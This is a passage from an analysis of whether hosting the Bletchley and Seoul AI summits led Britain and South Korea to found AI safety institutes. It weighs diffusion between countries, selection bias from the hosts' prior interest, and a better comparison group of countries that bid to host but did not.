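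The countries also copied one another. Japan named the British and American institutes as partners, and Korean officials then visited all three countries before opening their own. The four non-hosts with institutes by the end of 2024 are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence, and may be closer to one decision in London and Washington that others followed. Anthropologists and statisticians call this Galton's problem. Because of it, the 80% estimate applies only to a world in which Bletchley had taken place, and can't be used to judge whether South Korea would have founded an institute if no country had held a summit.

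Britain and South Korea were both interested in AI or digital policy before they hosted summits. Britain had set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, which became its institute after the summit, and Yoon had been campaigning for international digital rules since 2022. Governments like these would probably have founded institutes earlier than average even if hosting had no effect, so a simple comparison with other countries should overstate the effect of hosting. Even with this bias, South Korea opened its institute no earlier than Canada and much later than Japan, which makes it harder to argue that hosting gave it much of a head start.

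A better comparison would use countries that wanted the second summit and did not get it, because they would have been about as interested as South Korea. Britain may have considered other candidates in autumn 2023, and its files could show who they were. If most of them had founded institutes by the end of 2024 without hosting, then hosting would explain little beyond the date of Yoon's announcement.
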